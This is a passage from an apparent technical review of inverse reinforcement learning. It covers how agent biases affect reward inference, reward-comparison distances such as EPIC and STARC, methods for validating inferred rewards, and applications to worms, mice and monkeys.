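These results are encouraging for problems with a single unknown number, but the negative theorems depend on being able to choose among many rewards. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assumed only one reward fits the data best, which is rarely true in practice. They add that the squared error can be small even when two rewards rank policies in opposite orders.

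### Biases that make the reward easier to infer

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated biases by changing the equation that defines an optimal agent's values, one part at a time. Changing the transition probabilities, for example, produced agents that were too optimistic or believed they could control chance events, and changing the discounting produced short-sighted agents.

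The experiment used 20 random worlds, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. An observer who knew the agent's bias watched up to 30 steps and computed the exact posterior over the reward functions. All but one type of bias, at some strength, led the observer to give the true reward a higher probability than perfectly rational behaviour did, and optimism raised that probability most. The exception was a bias that distorted gains and losses.

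This is because a rational agent often does the same thing under different rewards, like the cyclist who takes the river route for any hill penalty above 2.8. On one of their grids, a rational agent always walked around a hole to a reward of 4, whether a nearer square was worth 1 or nothing. A short-sighted agent went to the nearer square when it was worth 1, so its behaviour revealed the reward.

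They found the same in a simulation of a car merging into traffic. They measured log loss, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability an observer gives to the true reward. With four possible rewards, an observer with no information would have a loss of 1.39. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the loss after watching was 1.38, because the driver merged between the same two cars whatever the reward. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, the loss fell to 0.69, because the driver left the road to overtake if the reward for speed was high enough.

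Wrongly assuming the softmax rule did a lot of harm, and could leave the observer with worse beliefs than if he had never watched the agent. Hong and colleagues found gradual changes as a bias grew from nothing, but these agents were often far from the softmax rule, so the two results don't conflict. Assuming the right type of bias often gave better results than assuming the softmax rule, even when the assumed strength was wrong. Mistaking one kind of short-sightedness for another also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness altogether. All of these agents were simulated, and real people have several biases at once.

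Uncertainty can help in a similar way. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) considers people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts, such as a doctor who must weigh treating a healthy patient against missing a sick one. The paper proves that it is easier to infer how a person weighs the two mistakes when the cases are more uncertain, and that with enough uncertainty this is possible even if the person decides suboptimally.

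### False beliefs and broken resolutions

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, inferred biases and preferences together. In this approach, the observer extends Bayesian IRL by treating the agent's beliefs b and a bias parameter k as unknown too. If the priors are independent,

p(R, b, k | D) ∝ p(D | R, b, k) p(R) p(b) p(k)

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent in the two-button world is wrong about which button leads to A and which to B. Watching it press right 88% of the time won't change this figure if the observer considers a preference for A as plausible as an equally strong one for B, because a mistaken agent that wanted A would press right just as often as a well-informed one that wanted B. But once the agent can see where it lands, a mistaken agent should correct itself and start pressing left.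 If it still presses right, it is less likely to have been mistaken. Watching an agent receive information can therefore help to separate what it believes from what it wants.

People may also change their minds as a reward approaches. Shah and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later takes the $100 immediately rather than wait a day for the $110. Someone with a constant discount factor would never do this, because a day's wait always reduces the value by the same proportion. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward t days away is worth its amount divided by 1 + kt. If k is 0.2, the $100 is worth 14.3 and the $110 is worth 15.3 when the first reward is 30 days away, so the person prefers the $110. When that day arrives, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 is worth 91.7, so the person prefers the $100.

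How such a person behaves also depends on whether she expects to change her mind. In Shah and colleagues' simulations, a naive agent set off for a large reward, passed a smaller one and stopped there. A sophisticated agent foresaw the temptation and took a longer, more dangerous route to avoid it. An observer who assumed a constant discount factor could conclude that the naive agent liked the small reward best and that the sophisticated one disliked it, even though both had the same reward function. The softmax rule doesn't solve this problem because it treats lapses as random, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated lapses mislead an observer who relies on it.

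According to Hong and colleagues, Reddy and colleagues inferred rewards more accurately by learning how demonstrators thought the world worked. Biologists have also modelled the beliefs of animals. However, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that most such methods assume the agent's policy is fixed. It instead studies how to infer the reward of an agent that is still learning, without assuming that the agent is close to optimal.

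### Estimating patience along with the reward

In the two-button world, the original presses determine only the product of the discount factor, γ, and the gap between B and A, which is 1.99. To separate the two, the experimenter could add a corridor after each button, so that the agent arrives one step later. The log-odds of pressing right should then fall from γ × 2.21 to γ² × 2.21, so dividing the new figure by the old one gives γ. If γ is 0.9, the share of right presses falls from 88% to 85.7%. This change is so small that even with 10,000 presses in each condition, the 95% interval for γ would run from about 0.86 to 0.94.

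Researchers who cannot add delays must rely on differences in timing already present in the behaviour. In the thesis *Learning the Discount Factor in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng (2023) extended maximum-entropy IRL to estimate the discount factor and the reward weights together. Zheng also corrected several small errors in an earlier method by Giwa and Lee, and showed by experiment that the objective is neither convex nor concave, so a search can stop at a combination that is not the best one.

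Zheng applied the method to wild vervet monkeys choosing between feeding platforms. Monkeys that foraged alone appeared farsighted, while the estimated discount factor of monkeys that competed depended on their social rank. Zheng assumed that each monkey discounts at a constant rate, so the estimates could be misleading if monkeys discount hyperbolically. Skalse and Abate leave open whether hyperbolic models are as sensitive to small errors as models with a constant discount factor.

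## How can an inferred reward be checked?

An inferred reward can fit the behaviour closely and still be wrong, for instance because the observer assumed the wrong discount factor. An analyst can look for such failures with a series of tests, the first of which need only a computer and the recorded behaviour. Later tests need access to the agent or other evidence about it.

### Recovering a reward that the analyst chose

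Before she trusts a method on real data, the analyst can test it on a simulated agent whose reward she has chosen. She simulates as much behaviour as she has from the real agent and checks whether the method recovers the chosen reward. In the two-button world, she could make B worth 2.21 more than A and simulate many runs of 100 presses. The estimates would spread over a range about as wide as the 95% interval calculated earlier, so she would know that 100 presses are too few to distinguish a gap of 2.2 from one of 2.0.

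She should also simulate agents that break the method's assumptions. If the agent's discount factor is 0.5 and the method assumes 0.9, the estimated gap is about 1.23 and fits the presses perfectly. If the agent has no goal and presses right 88% of the time out of habit, the estimate is still 2.21. Recovering the chosen reward shows that the method and the amount of data are good enough for agents of the simulated kind, but not that the real agent is of that kind.

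In a larger world, the analyst also needs a way to measure how close the recovered reward is to the chosen one. The obvious measure, the state-by-state difference between them, is unreliable. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that two rewards can be far apart by this measure and still rank all policies in the same order, as rescaled copies do. They can also be very close and rank all policies in opposite orders.

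Shaping can make two equivalent rewards look unrelated. For example, if the discount factor γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 for every step that starts in state B is equivalent to a reward of 9 for every step that ends in B.

| Step | 10 for starting in B | 9 for ending in B | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | −4.5 |
| A to B | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |
| B to A | 10 | 0 | −4.5 |
| B to B | 10 | 9 | 4.5 |

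The two rewards differ by up to 10 on a single step, and their correlation over the four steps is zero. But they differ only by potential shaping, with a potential of 10 for B and 0 for A, so they always lead to the same behaviour.

### The EPIC distance

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance that ignores shaping and scale, which they called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). Let m(s) be the average reward for a step that starts in s, taken over random actions and random next states, and let M be the average of m(s) over random starting states. The calculation has three steps:

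1. Convert each reward to a canonical form, C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM.
2. Choose a set of transitions to compare, known as the coverage distribution, and compute the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over it.
3. Compute the distance, √((1 − ρ)/2).

For the step from B to A, the first reward in the table gives 10 + 0 − 10 − 4.5 = −4.5, and the second gives 0 + 4.05 − 4.5 − 4.05 = −4.5. The two rewards also match on the other steps, so their correlation is 1 and their distance is 0. Uncorrelated rewards have a distance of 0.71, and opposite rewards have a distance of 1.

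The distance depends on the coverage distribution. A third reward gives 9 for pressing the right button, and its canonical form is 4.5 for right and −4.5 for left. Under the original wiring, right always leads to B, so the distance between this reward and the reward for B is 0 if the analyst compares only the steps that this wiring allows. The distance is 0.71 if she includes every combination of state, button and next state, and 1 if she uses the steps that the swapped wiring allows. An analyst who samples only from the recorded behaviour may therefore accept the wrong reward.

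Gleave and colleagues built a reward to show that a wrong reward can seem correct when it is checked only on an expert's behaviour. In a maze where a point has to get round a wall to a goal, their "Mirage" reward matched the true one except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it was larger than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 when measured on an expert's paths, but 0.40 on a mixture of expert and random movement. They recommend comparing rewards on a wide range of plausible transitions.

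They also proved that the distance limits how much an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward. If it follows the best policy for the inferred reward, its loss under the true reward R is at most

16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is the overall size of the true reward, and K is large if the coverage distribution neglects transitions that the two optimal policies make. This holds in new environments as well.

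### STARC

Skalse and colleagues object that ‖R‖ can be enormous even when the best and worst policies earn almost the same, in which case the bound is uninformative. EPIC also treats two rewards as different when they differ only in how they divide an action's reward among its possible outcomes, a difference that matters only if the environment changes. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on transitions unlike those in their training data, where their outputs may be inaccurate. It makes an intermediate proposal, DARD, which takes the transition probabilities into account, but Skalse and colleagues show that rewards for impossible transitions can still affect DARD.

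Their own family of distances, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), also has three steps:

1. Pick any fixed policy, such as acting at random, and compute its values V under the reward. Replace the reward for each action by the average of R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′) over the possible next states.
2. Divide the result by its overall size, unless it is zero everywhere.
3. Measure the distance between the two standardised rewards, for example as the square root of the summed squared differences.

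Under the original wiring, an agent that presses at random and gets 10 for starting in B has values of 45 in A and 55 in B. Pressing right in A therefore gives 0 − 45 + 0.9 × 55 = 4.5. If the agent instead gets 9 for ending in B, both values are 45, and pressing right in A gives 9 − 45 + 0.9 × 45 = 4.5. Pressing left in A gives −4.5 under both rewards. The results are the same in B, so the STARC distance is 0.

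The STARC distance between liking B and liking the button is also 0 under the original wiring, but it rises to 2, the maximum for this version of STARC, when the wires are swapped. This change is correct because STARC measures whether two rewards rank all policies in the same order in one particular environment. An analyst who wants to predict behaviour in another environment has to calculate the distance for that environment too.

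Skalse and colleagues proved that a small STARC distance between two rewards is sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. They also compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.856 for a STARC distance, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. In a simulated robot arm with continuous movements, they had to estimate the distance by sampling. A shaped copy of the true reward, which should be at distance 0, came out at 0.90, and the true reward's exact opposite came out at 1.71. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly, but an estimate of 0.90 did not indicate that a reward was wrong.

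Such distances suit cases where the true reward is available, according to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Analysts can therefore use them to check a reward inferred in a simulation, but they have no true reward to compare against for a bee, so the remaining tests are based on behaviour.

### Predicting actions left out of the fit

The analyst can infer the reward from part of the recorded behaviour and use it to predict the rest. She should hold back whole trips or days, because neighbouring steps within a trip tend to be alike, and splitting them between the two parts would make prediction look easier than it is.

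The score means little without a comparison. In the two-button world, random guessing predicts half the presses correctly. A crude model of habit, which predicts that the agent will repeat its last press, is correct 79% of the time. Under the inferred reward, the right button is always the more likely press, and predicting it is correct 88% of the time. But an imitation model that only counts past presses also scores 88%. The inferred reward beats the first two, so it captures a regularity in the agent's choices, but its tie with imitation means that this regularity need not be a goal.

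A flexible imitation model is also a useful benchmark for larger problems. If it predicts much better than the reward does, the reward has missed something in the behaviour. If a reward with only a handful of weights predicts as well on a long and varied record, the result is more impressive, because the imitation model had far more freedom to fit. An analyst shouldn't require the reward to predict better, though, because in the comparisons that Adams and colleagues describe, IRL's clearest advantage came when the environment changed.

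### Predicting what the agent does after a change

The most useful change is one for which the remaining explanations predict different behaviour. For example, if an agent may like either B or the right button, the two explanations predict different choices after the wires are swapped. The analyst should write down her prediction before she looks at the new behaviour, so that she can't adjust the reward to fit.

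A reward inferred from one environment can easily fail in new ones. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports an experiment with simulated experts in random environments with 20 states and five actions. After 100 demonstrations, the researchers tested each method in 1,000 new environments and recorded its worst loss relative to the expert. With a reward inferred from a single environment, the loss was 0.18, slightly worse than the 0.15 from behavioural cloning. When the demonstrations were spread evenly over ten environments, the loss from the inferred reward fell to 0.03.

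The choice of environments mattered too. In a second set of ten, some much more alike than others, spreading the demonstrations evenly gave a loss of 0.196, hardly better than cloning at 0.200. Choosing the most informative environment each time reduced the loss to 0.126. In another experiment, the algorithm often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that all the squares it could reach were worth the same.

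A correct prediction rules out the explanations that predicted something else, but only for changes like the one tested. A wrong prediction is harder to interpret, because either the inferred reward may be wrong or the agent may not yet have noticed the change. Testing the agent again after it has had time to learn the new wiring can help to show which is the case.

### Training a new agent on the inferred reward

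One test is to train a new agent on the inferred reward and compare its behaviour with the original agent's. If they match, the reward is enough to produce the behaviour, but it may not be the original agent's reward. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C. If the inferred reward ranks A first but C above B, the new agent will still go to A, and nobody will notice the error until A is unavailable. A correct reward can also fail the test, because training may go wrong.

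A new agent used to test an inferred reward has to be trained from scratch. In Gleave and colleagues' maze, the policy that adversarial IRL trained alongside the reward scored −5.43, close to the −5.19 of an agent trained on the true reward, but a new agent trained on the finished reward scored −27.3. The inferred reward was probably reasonable along the paths that the first policy took, but not in the other places an untrained agent goes. Its large EPIC distance from the true reward, 0.57, was a sign of this problem. A reward learned from preference comparisons had a distance of 0.07 and produced an agent that scored −5.57.

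EPIC doesn't always predict the result of training so well. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), language models wrote reward functions for simulated robots. Most were much closer to the reference reward than random ones were, but their EPIC distance from it had almost no correlation with how well the trained robots ranked on each task (−0.08 on one set of tasks and 0.08 on another). One likely reason is that EPIC ignores shaping, which can make the best policy much easier or harder to learn.

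The same work shows why the analyst should watch the new agent as well as add up its reward. Nine of 67 policies trained on tasks that included walking and crawling for a humanoid robot earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but the two researchers who acted as raters judged all nine unnatural. A scripted robot that hopped along facing backwards earned a comparable reward.

### Reading a reward stored in a neural network

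A reward function represented by a neural network is harder to interpret than one defined by a short list of weights. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, an early attempt at this, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained networks to predict the true reward directly, an easier task than IRL, and then examined what the networks had learned. They used saliency maps, which show how strongly each part of the input affects the output, and occlusion maps, which show how the output changes when part of the image is blurred.

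One network took as input pictures of a small grid in which an agent earned 1 for reaching a goal square. The saliency map showed that its output depended almost entirely on the picture after each move, although the true reward also depends on the picture before the move, which shows where the goal was. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network output 0 if a goal was visible and 1 if none was, since the agent covers the goal when it reaches it. They tested this with handmade pictures. The output was close to 1 when they removed the goal, close to 0 when there were two goals and the agent had just reached one, and negative when there were many goals.

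Another network learned to predict the reward in the Atari game Seaquest largely from the score on the screen. In Breakout, where the displayed score changes one step too late to be useful, the network attended to the ball.

Finding a strange rule doesn't show that the behaviour will be wrong. Agents trained on the goal-hiding reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true one, even in a grid with two goals. That reward would fail badly if the grid contained an object that removed every goal, because an agent would head straight for it. The maps show what the output depends on, but not which changes in output affect behaviour.

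Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, simplified rewards before inspecting them. Their program searches through the shaped versions of a reward for one that is close to zero on most transitions or changes as little as possible from step to step. In a 10 × 10 grid with a single rewarded square, they obscured the reward with random shaping, and the program recovered a reward close to the original.

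Rewards learned from simulated preferences stayed noisy after shaping, and those from adversarial IRL remained far from the true reward. Whatever shaping fails to remove may be a real error in the learned reward.

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) reviews methods that learn the reward as a decision tree, and warns that such readable forms can make the reward perform worse. It instead uses alternative trajectories to explain a reward that has already been learned, a method that works for any kind of reward function.

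### Changing what the agent is supposed to want

An analyst can test a reward network by feeding it altered pictures, but to check whether the inferred reward matches the agent's motives, she has to change the agent's surroundings. Michaud and colleagues describe a system that learns from a human driver's behaviour to reward braking while the dashboard brake light is on. The light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so it predicts the behaviour perfectly. If the analyst covered the light, the driver would brake as before, which would show that the light had never been a motive.

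An inferred reward also predicts how large the effect of an intervention should be. If state B offers food and the experimenter halves its value to the agent, the gap should fall from 2.21 to about 1.1, and right presses from 88% to 73%. An agent that presses right because it likes the button would keep pressing it as often. The predicted size is less certain than the predicted direction, because halving the amount of food may reduce its value to the agent by less than half. Changing something that has no weight in the inferred reward is also a useful check, because the agent should ignore it.

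If altering a feature changes behaviour as predicted, that feature affects what the agent does. But the behaviour may have changed because of a belief rather than a desire. For example, a smaller portion might lead the agent to expect that the food will soon run out.

### Comparing with other evidence

Evidence that wasn't used to infer the reward can expose errors that every test on behaviour would miss. An economist could compare a depot manager's inferred cost of replacing an engine with the depot's invoices, and a neuroscientist could compare an animal's inferred rewards with recordings of dopamine. Agreement is most convincing when other candidate rewards fit the same evidence worse. For example, many quantities rise as an animal approaches food, so a correlation between one of them and an inferred reward is weak support for that particular reward.

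Where there is no such evidence, Gleave and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between rewards inferred by different methods or from different data. A reward that several methods infer is more likely to be right, but methods that all assume the softmax rule can be wrong in the same way.

### Testing an agent with a few questions

Sometimes the analyst doesn't need to know the agent's whole reward, only whether the agent will act as she wants. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) compare this check to a driving test. They count an agent as aligned if its policy is optimal under the human's reward. They assume that the agent acts optimally for its own reward, which is a weighted sum of features that the human also uses.

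Their method starts from the human's reward. In each state, it compares each best action with each worse one and writes down an inequality that the agent's weights w must satisfy:

w · (features that follow from the best action − features that follow from the worse one) > 0

The method discards the many inequalities that are redundant. An agent whose reward weights satisfy the rest is aligned. The inequalities are strict, so a reward of zero everywhere does not satisfy them.

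If the analyst can't read the agent's reward weights, she can ask the agent which of two paths it prefers. In a grid world where the human's reward is 50 for reaching the goal, −1 for each white square and −50 for each water square, two such questions are enough to check the agent's reward. One checks whether the agent would rather reach the goal than cross more white squares, and the other checks whether it prefers white squares to water. Asking the agent what it would do in a given state gives no guarantee, because it might act differently next time.

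Brown and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated driving task in which the human could only compare paths. With a simulated human, one six-question test classified every candidate reward correctly. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%.

The assumption of shared features is the most restrictive. Under it, a human in the two-button world who cares only about B needs to ask only whether the agent would rather be in B or in A. But suppose the agent values B at 0.5 more than A and also gets a reward of 1.54 for pressing the right button. It will truthfully answer that it prefers B, and under the original wiring it will press right 88% of the time. After the swap, it will still press right 75% of the time, even though that button now leads to A.

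## What has the method shown about animals?

Biologists cannot check an inferred reward against the animal's true reward, so they judge it by how well it predicts behaviour and by whether it changes sensibly when they starve the animal or damage part of its nervous system. Some have also compared it with brain recordings.

### Worms on a temperature gradient

Yamaguchi and colleagues studied *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a tiny worm that remembers the temperature at which it grew up. It seeks out that temperature if it was fed there and avoids it if it starved. The researchers raised worms at 20°C, put 80 to 150 at a time on a plate that was six degrees warmer at one end than the other, and tracked each worm for an hour. The worms started in the middle of the plate, which was at 17, 20 or 23°C.

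They described a worm's state by two numbers, the temperature and how fast it was changing. They left out its position on the plate because a worm can't sense it. They also allowed for the fact that a crawling worm tends to keep going in the same direction. If P(s′ | s) is the probability of each next state when the worm just carries on, and v is the value of a state, then a worm that steers moves according to

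π(s′ | s) ∝ P(s′ | s) exp(v(s′))

For example, if carrying on would lead to either of two states equally often, and one is worth 1 more than the other, the worm reaches the better one 73% of the time. Steering has a cost, which grows with the difference between π and P. The researchers looked for the values that made the recorded movements most probable, with a penalty for large differences between neighbouring states. On simulated worms this penalty cut the squared error by 88%. The reward then follows from the values:

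r(s) = v(s) − log Σ P(s′ | s) exp(v(s′))

Fed worms most valued a steady 20°C. Below 20°C they valued warming, and above it they valued cooling. They also valued a constant temperature, whatever it was, which fits an old observation that worms often crawl along lines of equal temperature. Starved worms still valued a constant temperature, but they valued 20°C less than the temperatures around it and no longer valued warming or cooling as such.

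The researchers then killed particular neurons. Without the AFD neurons, which respond to changes in temperature, worms headed for the cold, and the rate of change no longer affected their values. Killing two other types of neuron, AWC and ASI, made little difference. AWC neurons also respond to changes in temperature, but the experiment suggests that worms don't need them for this task.

Biologists already knew that fed worms gather at 20°C, and IRL added an account of how they get there. The inferred values combined the temperature with its rate of change, much as an engineer's controller slows down as it nears its target, rather than showing a simple preference for temperatures closer to 20°C or an abrupt switch between wanting warming and wanting cooling. In support of this, a model that used both measures predicted new movements better than one that used temperature alone, and simulated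 worms that followed the inferred values gathered near 20°C from starting points of 15, 20 and 25°C. The researchers also shuffled the temperature records 1,000 times and found that the original patterns were stronger than chance would explain (p < 0.001). The model did not explain the worms' sharp turns, which were rare in the data.

These findings are mostly about values, which combine what a worm wants with how it gets it. A worm that wanted only to be at 20°C would still value warming when it was cold. The AFD result is also ambiguous about goals, because a worm that can no longer sense warming and cooling may want the same things as before but be worse at finding them. The analysis, however, assumes that every worm can sense both temperature and its rate of change.

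*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mentions several other early applications. Hirakawa and colleagues inferred from the tracks of shearwaters, a kind of seabird, that males and females prefer different migration routes. Pinsler and colleagues used IRL to work out which pigeons in a flock lead and which follow. Sezener and colleagues mapped the rewards of rats in a square enclosure before and after training. All of these studies assumed that one reward function governs everything the animal does, which is unlikely because an animal's goals change, for example from finding water to going home once it has drunk.

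### Thirsty mice in a dark maze

Most of the work on changing rewards uses one set of recordings, which Rosenberg and colleagues (2021) described in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*. Twenty mice could enter a dark maze with 127 junctions and dead ends over seven hours. Ten were thirsty, and one dead end in their maze had a port that gave water at most once every 90 seconds. The other ten had not been deprived of water, and their maze had no port. The thirsty mice learned the six-turn route to the port after only about ten successes. Even so, mice spent 90% of their time in the maze exploring.

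A single reward function can't describe a mouse that goes to the port and then heads home, because at the same junction it turns one way and later the other. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let the reward drift. They built it from a few maps u of the maze, each giving a reward to every location, and gave each map a weight α that changes with time:

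r_t(s) = α₁(t)u₁(s) + α₂(t)u₂(s) + …

In the model, each weight changes by a small random amount at every step. The mouse always follows the softmax rule and plans as though its current reward will last forever. The algorithm alternates between improving the maps with the weights fixed and improving the weights with the maps fixed.

The researchers fitted the model to 160 of 200 short, similar runs by thirsty mice. Two reward maps were enough, one with a high reward at the water port and the other with a high reward at the entrance, which was the way home. Water mattered most at the start of a run, but home mattered more after about six seconds. For mice that had not been short of water, the model again produced a home map, along with an "explore" map that had rewards scattered through the maze and a low reward at home. In both groups, a reward that drifted over time predicted the runs left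 out of the fitting much better than a fixed one did.

Ashwood and colleagues suggest that the mice headed home as thirst gave way to fatigue, but six seconds is a short time to become tired. The mice may simply have left because the port gave no more water for 90 seconds after a drink. Comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of thirst, because only the thirsty mice had a port. The worm experiment was better designed in this respect, since fed and starved worms crawled on the same gradients.

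### Motives that switch

The drifting weights change over time in the same way for every run, which can hide what each mouse did. Suppose ten mice set out for the port and, every second, one more switches entirely from wanting water to wanting to go home. The average interest in water would fall steadily over ten seconds, even though no mouse ever wanted both at once.

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, assumed that a mouse has a small number of reward functions, or intentions, and acts on one at a time. After each step, the mouse either keeps its intention or switches, with a probability that depends only on its current intention. Their algorithm uses its current estimates of the rewards and switching probabilities to calculate how likely each step is to belong to each intention. It then re-estimates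 each intention's reward function from the steps that probably belong to it, updates the switching probabilities, and repeats the process.

Zhu and colleagues analysed the same short runs. They chose the number of intentions using a score that penalises extra parameters, and two intentions scored best for each group. They labelled these "thirsty" and "tired" in one group and "exploring" and "tired" in the other. Mice in the first group were more likely to switch from "thirsty" to "tired" than the reverse. The model predicted new runs better than the drifting-reward model did, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that motives probably change in steps. But their method also infers each reward differently from the drifting-reward model, and it did better in a simulated test even when both had only one reward. Part of its advantage may therefore not come from switching.

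In their second experiment, nine mice chose between two water spouts, only one of which worked at a time. The working spout changed whenever a mouse had chosen mostly correctly for a while. The state was the mouse's last three choices and their outcomes. They settled on three intentions because these were easier to interpret, although two fitted about as well. In "exploitation", the mouse stayed with a spout that had just given water and left one that hadn't, and it chose correctly 86% of the time. In "disengaged", it stayed after a success but chose at random after a failure, and was right 64% of the time. In "exploration", it switched spouts whatever had happened, and was right 56% of the time. The mouse tended to explore just after the working spout had changed, and only for a few trials.

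### Rewards that depend on the past

Both these labyrinth studies had to pick out short, similar runs of about 20 steps each. Ke and colleagues dropped this restriction and analysed 238 stretches of 500 steps from the thirsty mice. In their model, SWIRL, the chance of switching goals depends on where the mouse is, so it can switch when it reaches the port. The reward depends on the mouse's previous location as well as its present one.

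They found three modes, which they called water, home and explore. In the water mode, reaching the port always had a high reward. In the explore mode, the reward was 0.7 for a mouse arriving from elsewhere, but for a mouse already at the port it was 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying. Ashwood and colleagues' maps could not represent this, because they gave a location the same reward however the mouse had got there. Zhu and colleagues' rewards also depended on the mouse's action, so they could favour leaving the port over staying, but in their model the chance of switching modes did not depend on where the mouse was. In new data, the water-mode stretches identified by the full model consistently ended near a visit to the port, whereas simpler versions identified water-mode stretches with no visit.

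The result makes sense for a port that gives water once every 90 seconds, but it has two explanations. The mouse may like leaving, or it may always like water and leave because it knows the port is empty. If the model's state recorded whether the port was ready, a fixed reward for water could explain why a mouse comes and then goes. Without that information, the model has to represent the mouse's knowledge as part of its goals.

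Ke and colleagues found that a memory of three or four locations improved the predictions further than a memory of two, but the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. Two locations already give 127² = 16,129 of them. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, replaced the list of past locations with a small neural network that summarises everything so far, which allows for motives that build up. In one of their simulations, an agent becomes more likely to abandon its goal each time it runs into a barrier, and the network's estimates tracked this hidden frustration. On the labyrinth recordings, they found the same three motives as Ke and colleagues. They report a log-likelihood of −0.65 per step on new data against −0.73 for SWIRL, meaning their model gave the mouse's actual moves a typical probability of 52% instead of 48%.

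All these models treat behaviour as a series of discrete steps. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) extends the approach to continuous movement. It represents the value of an action as a weighted sum of reusable motifs, with weights that change over time, and gets the reward by subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the value of the action. The motifs can describe a freely moving mouse, but the subtraction is practical only when the states are discrete, so the paper gives inferred rewards only for its discrete experiments.

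Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, developed a framework that allows an animal's objectives to both switch suddenly and change gradually. In mice hunting crickets, they inferred a small set of objectives that each mouse switched between during a hunt. In mice learning a labyrinth with cues, they inferred rewards that changed as the mice learned. Both models predicted new actions and could generate long stretches of behaviour that resembled the animals' own.

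### Inferring what the animal believes

An animal may not know what the researcher knows, as with a mouse that leaves an empty port or a worm without its AFD neurons. Inverse rational control deals with this by inferring the animal's beliefs and its reward together. It assumes that the animal acts sensibly given its beliefs, even if they are wrong.

The animal sees only an observation o, such as a glimpse or a smell, and not the state itself. It keeps a belief b, which gives a probability to every possible state. After taking action a and observing o, it updates the belief:

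b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Here O is the probability of the observation in each state, P is the transition probability, and the sum runs over the states the animal might have been in. Both O and P are what the animal believes the probabilities to be. The animal then takes the action with the highest expected reward given its belief about its current state. The researcher looks for the O, P and reward that make the recorded actions most probable. Since the researcher doesn't know exactly what the animal saw, the calculation has to allow for the observations it might have had.

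The standard example is a task in which a monkey catches "fireflies". The monkey uses a joystick to steer across a virtual plain towards a target that flashes briefly and disappears. It has to judge how far it has gone by watching the ground move past, and it gets a drink if it stops close enough to the target. Suppose the target is 4 metres away and the monkey stops at 5. If it knew where it was, it must have preferred to overshoot by a metre. But if it underestimates its speed by a fifth, it will believe at 5 metres that it has gone 4. One trial can't separate these explanations, but a second target 2 metres away could. The monkey would stop at 2.5 metres if it underestimates its speed and at 3 if it prefers to overshoot by a metre.

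Kwon and colleagues applied the method to this task in 2020. Solving the forward problem separately for each combination of beliefs and rewards would take far too long, so they trained one neural network to act well under any combination in a wide range. They could then quickly calculate how probable the recorded actions were under each combination. They showed that the method could recover the beliefs and rewards of simulated agents, but this did not establish whether it could do the same for monkeys.

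The method also gives neuroscientists something specific to look for. If an animal's behaviour implies that it believed at one moment that the target was 2 metres ahead, its neurons may carry that estimate. In another 2020 study, Zhengwei Wu and colleagues proposed reading the inferred beliefs from neural activity, then checking whether the activity changes from moment to moment as the belief formula predicts. They demonstrated this on simulated agents with artificial neurons. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues later recorded from the parietal cortex of monkeys steering to a hidden target. They could read from the neurons how far the monkey was from the target, and these estimates predicted how well it did on individual trials. This is good evidence that monkeys keep track of something they can't see. It doesn't show that an inferred reward is correct, because a monkey could have the same estimate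 of its position whatever it wanted.

### Inferred reward and dopamine

Dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning and motivation, is the obvious brain signal to compare with an inferred reward. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) makes this comparison using recordings from mice that wandered around an empty arena with nothing to work for.

The recordings came from a 2023 study by Markowitz and colleagues, who filmed the mice and measured dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region. Software had divided the behaviour into short units, such as grooming or sniffing. Wu and colleagues treated the current unit as the state and the next unit as the action, which gave ten states and ten actions. They analysed 159 sequences.

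Dopamine varies even when a mouse repeats the same step from one unit to the next, so Wu and colleagues inferred a range of possible rewards for each step instead of a single number. Most IRL methods require the animal's behaviour to earn at least as much on average as the alternatives. Wu and colleagues used a stricter condition, which is that for every amount z, the mouse's behaviour should be at least as likely as the alternative to earn more than z. The algorithm looks for rewards that violate this condition as little as possible.

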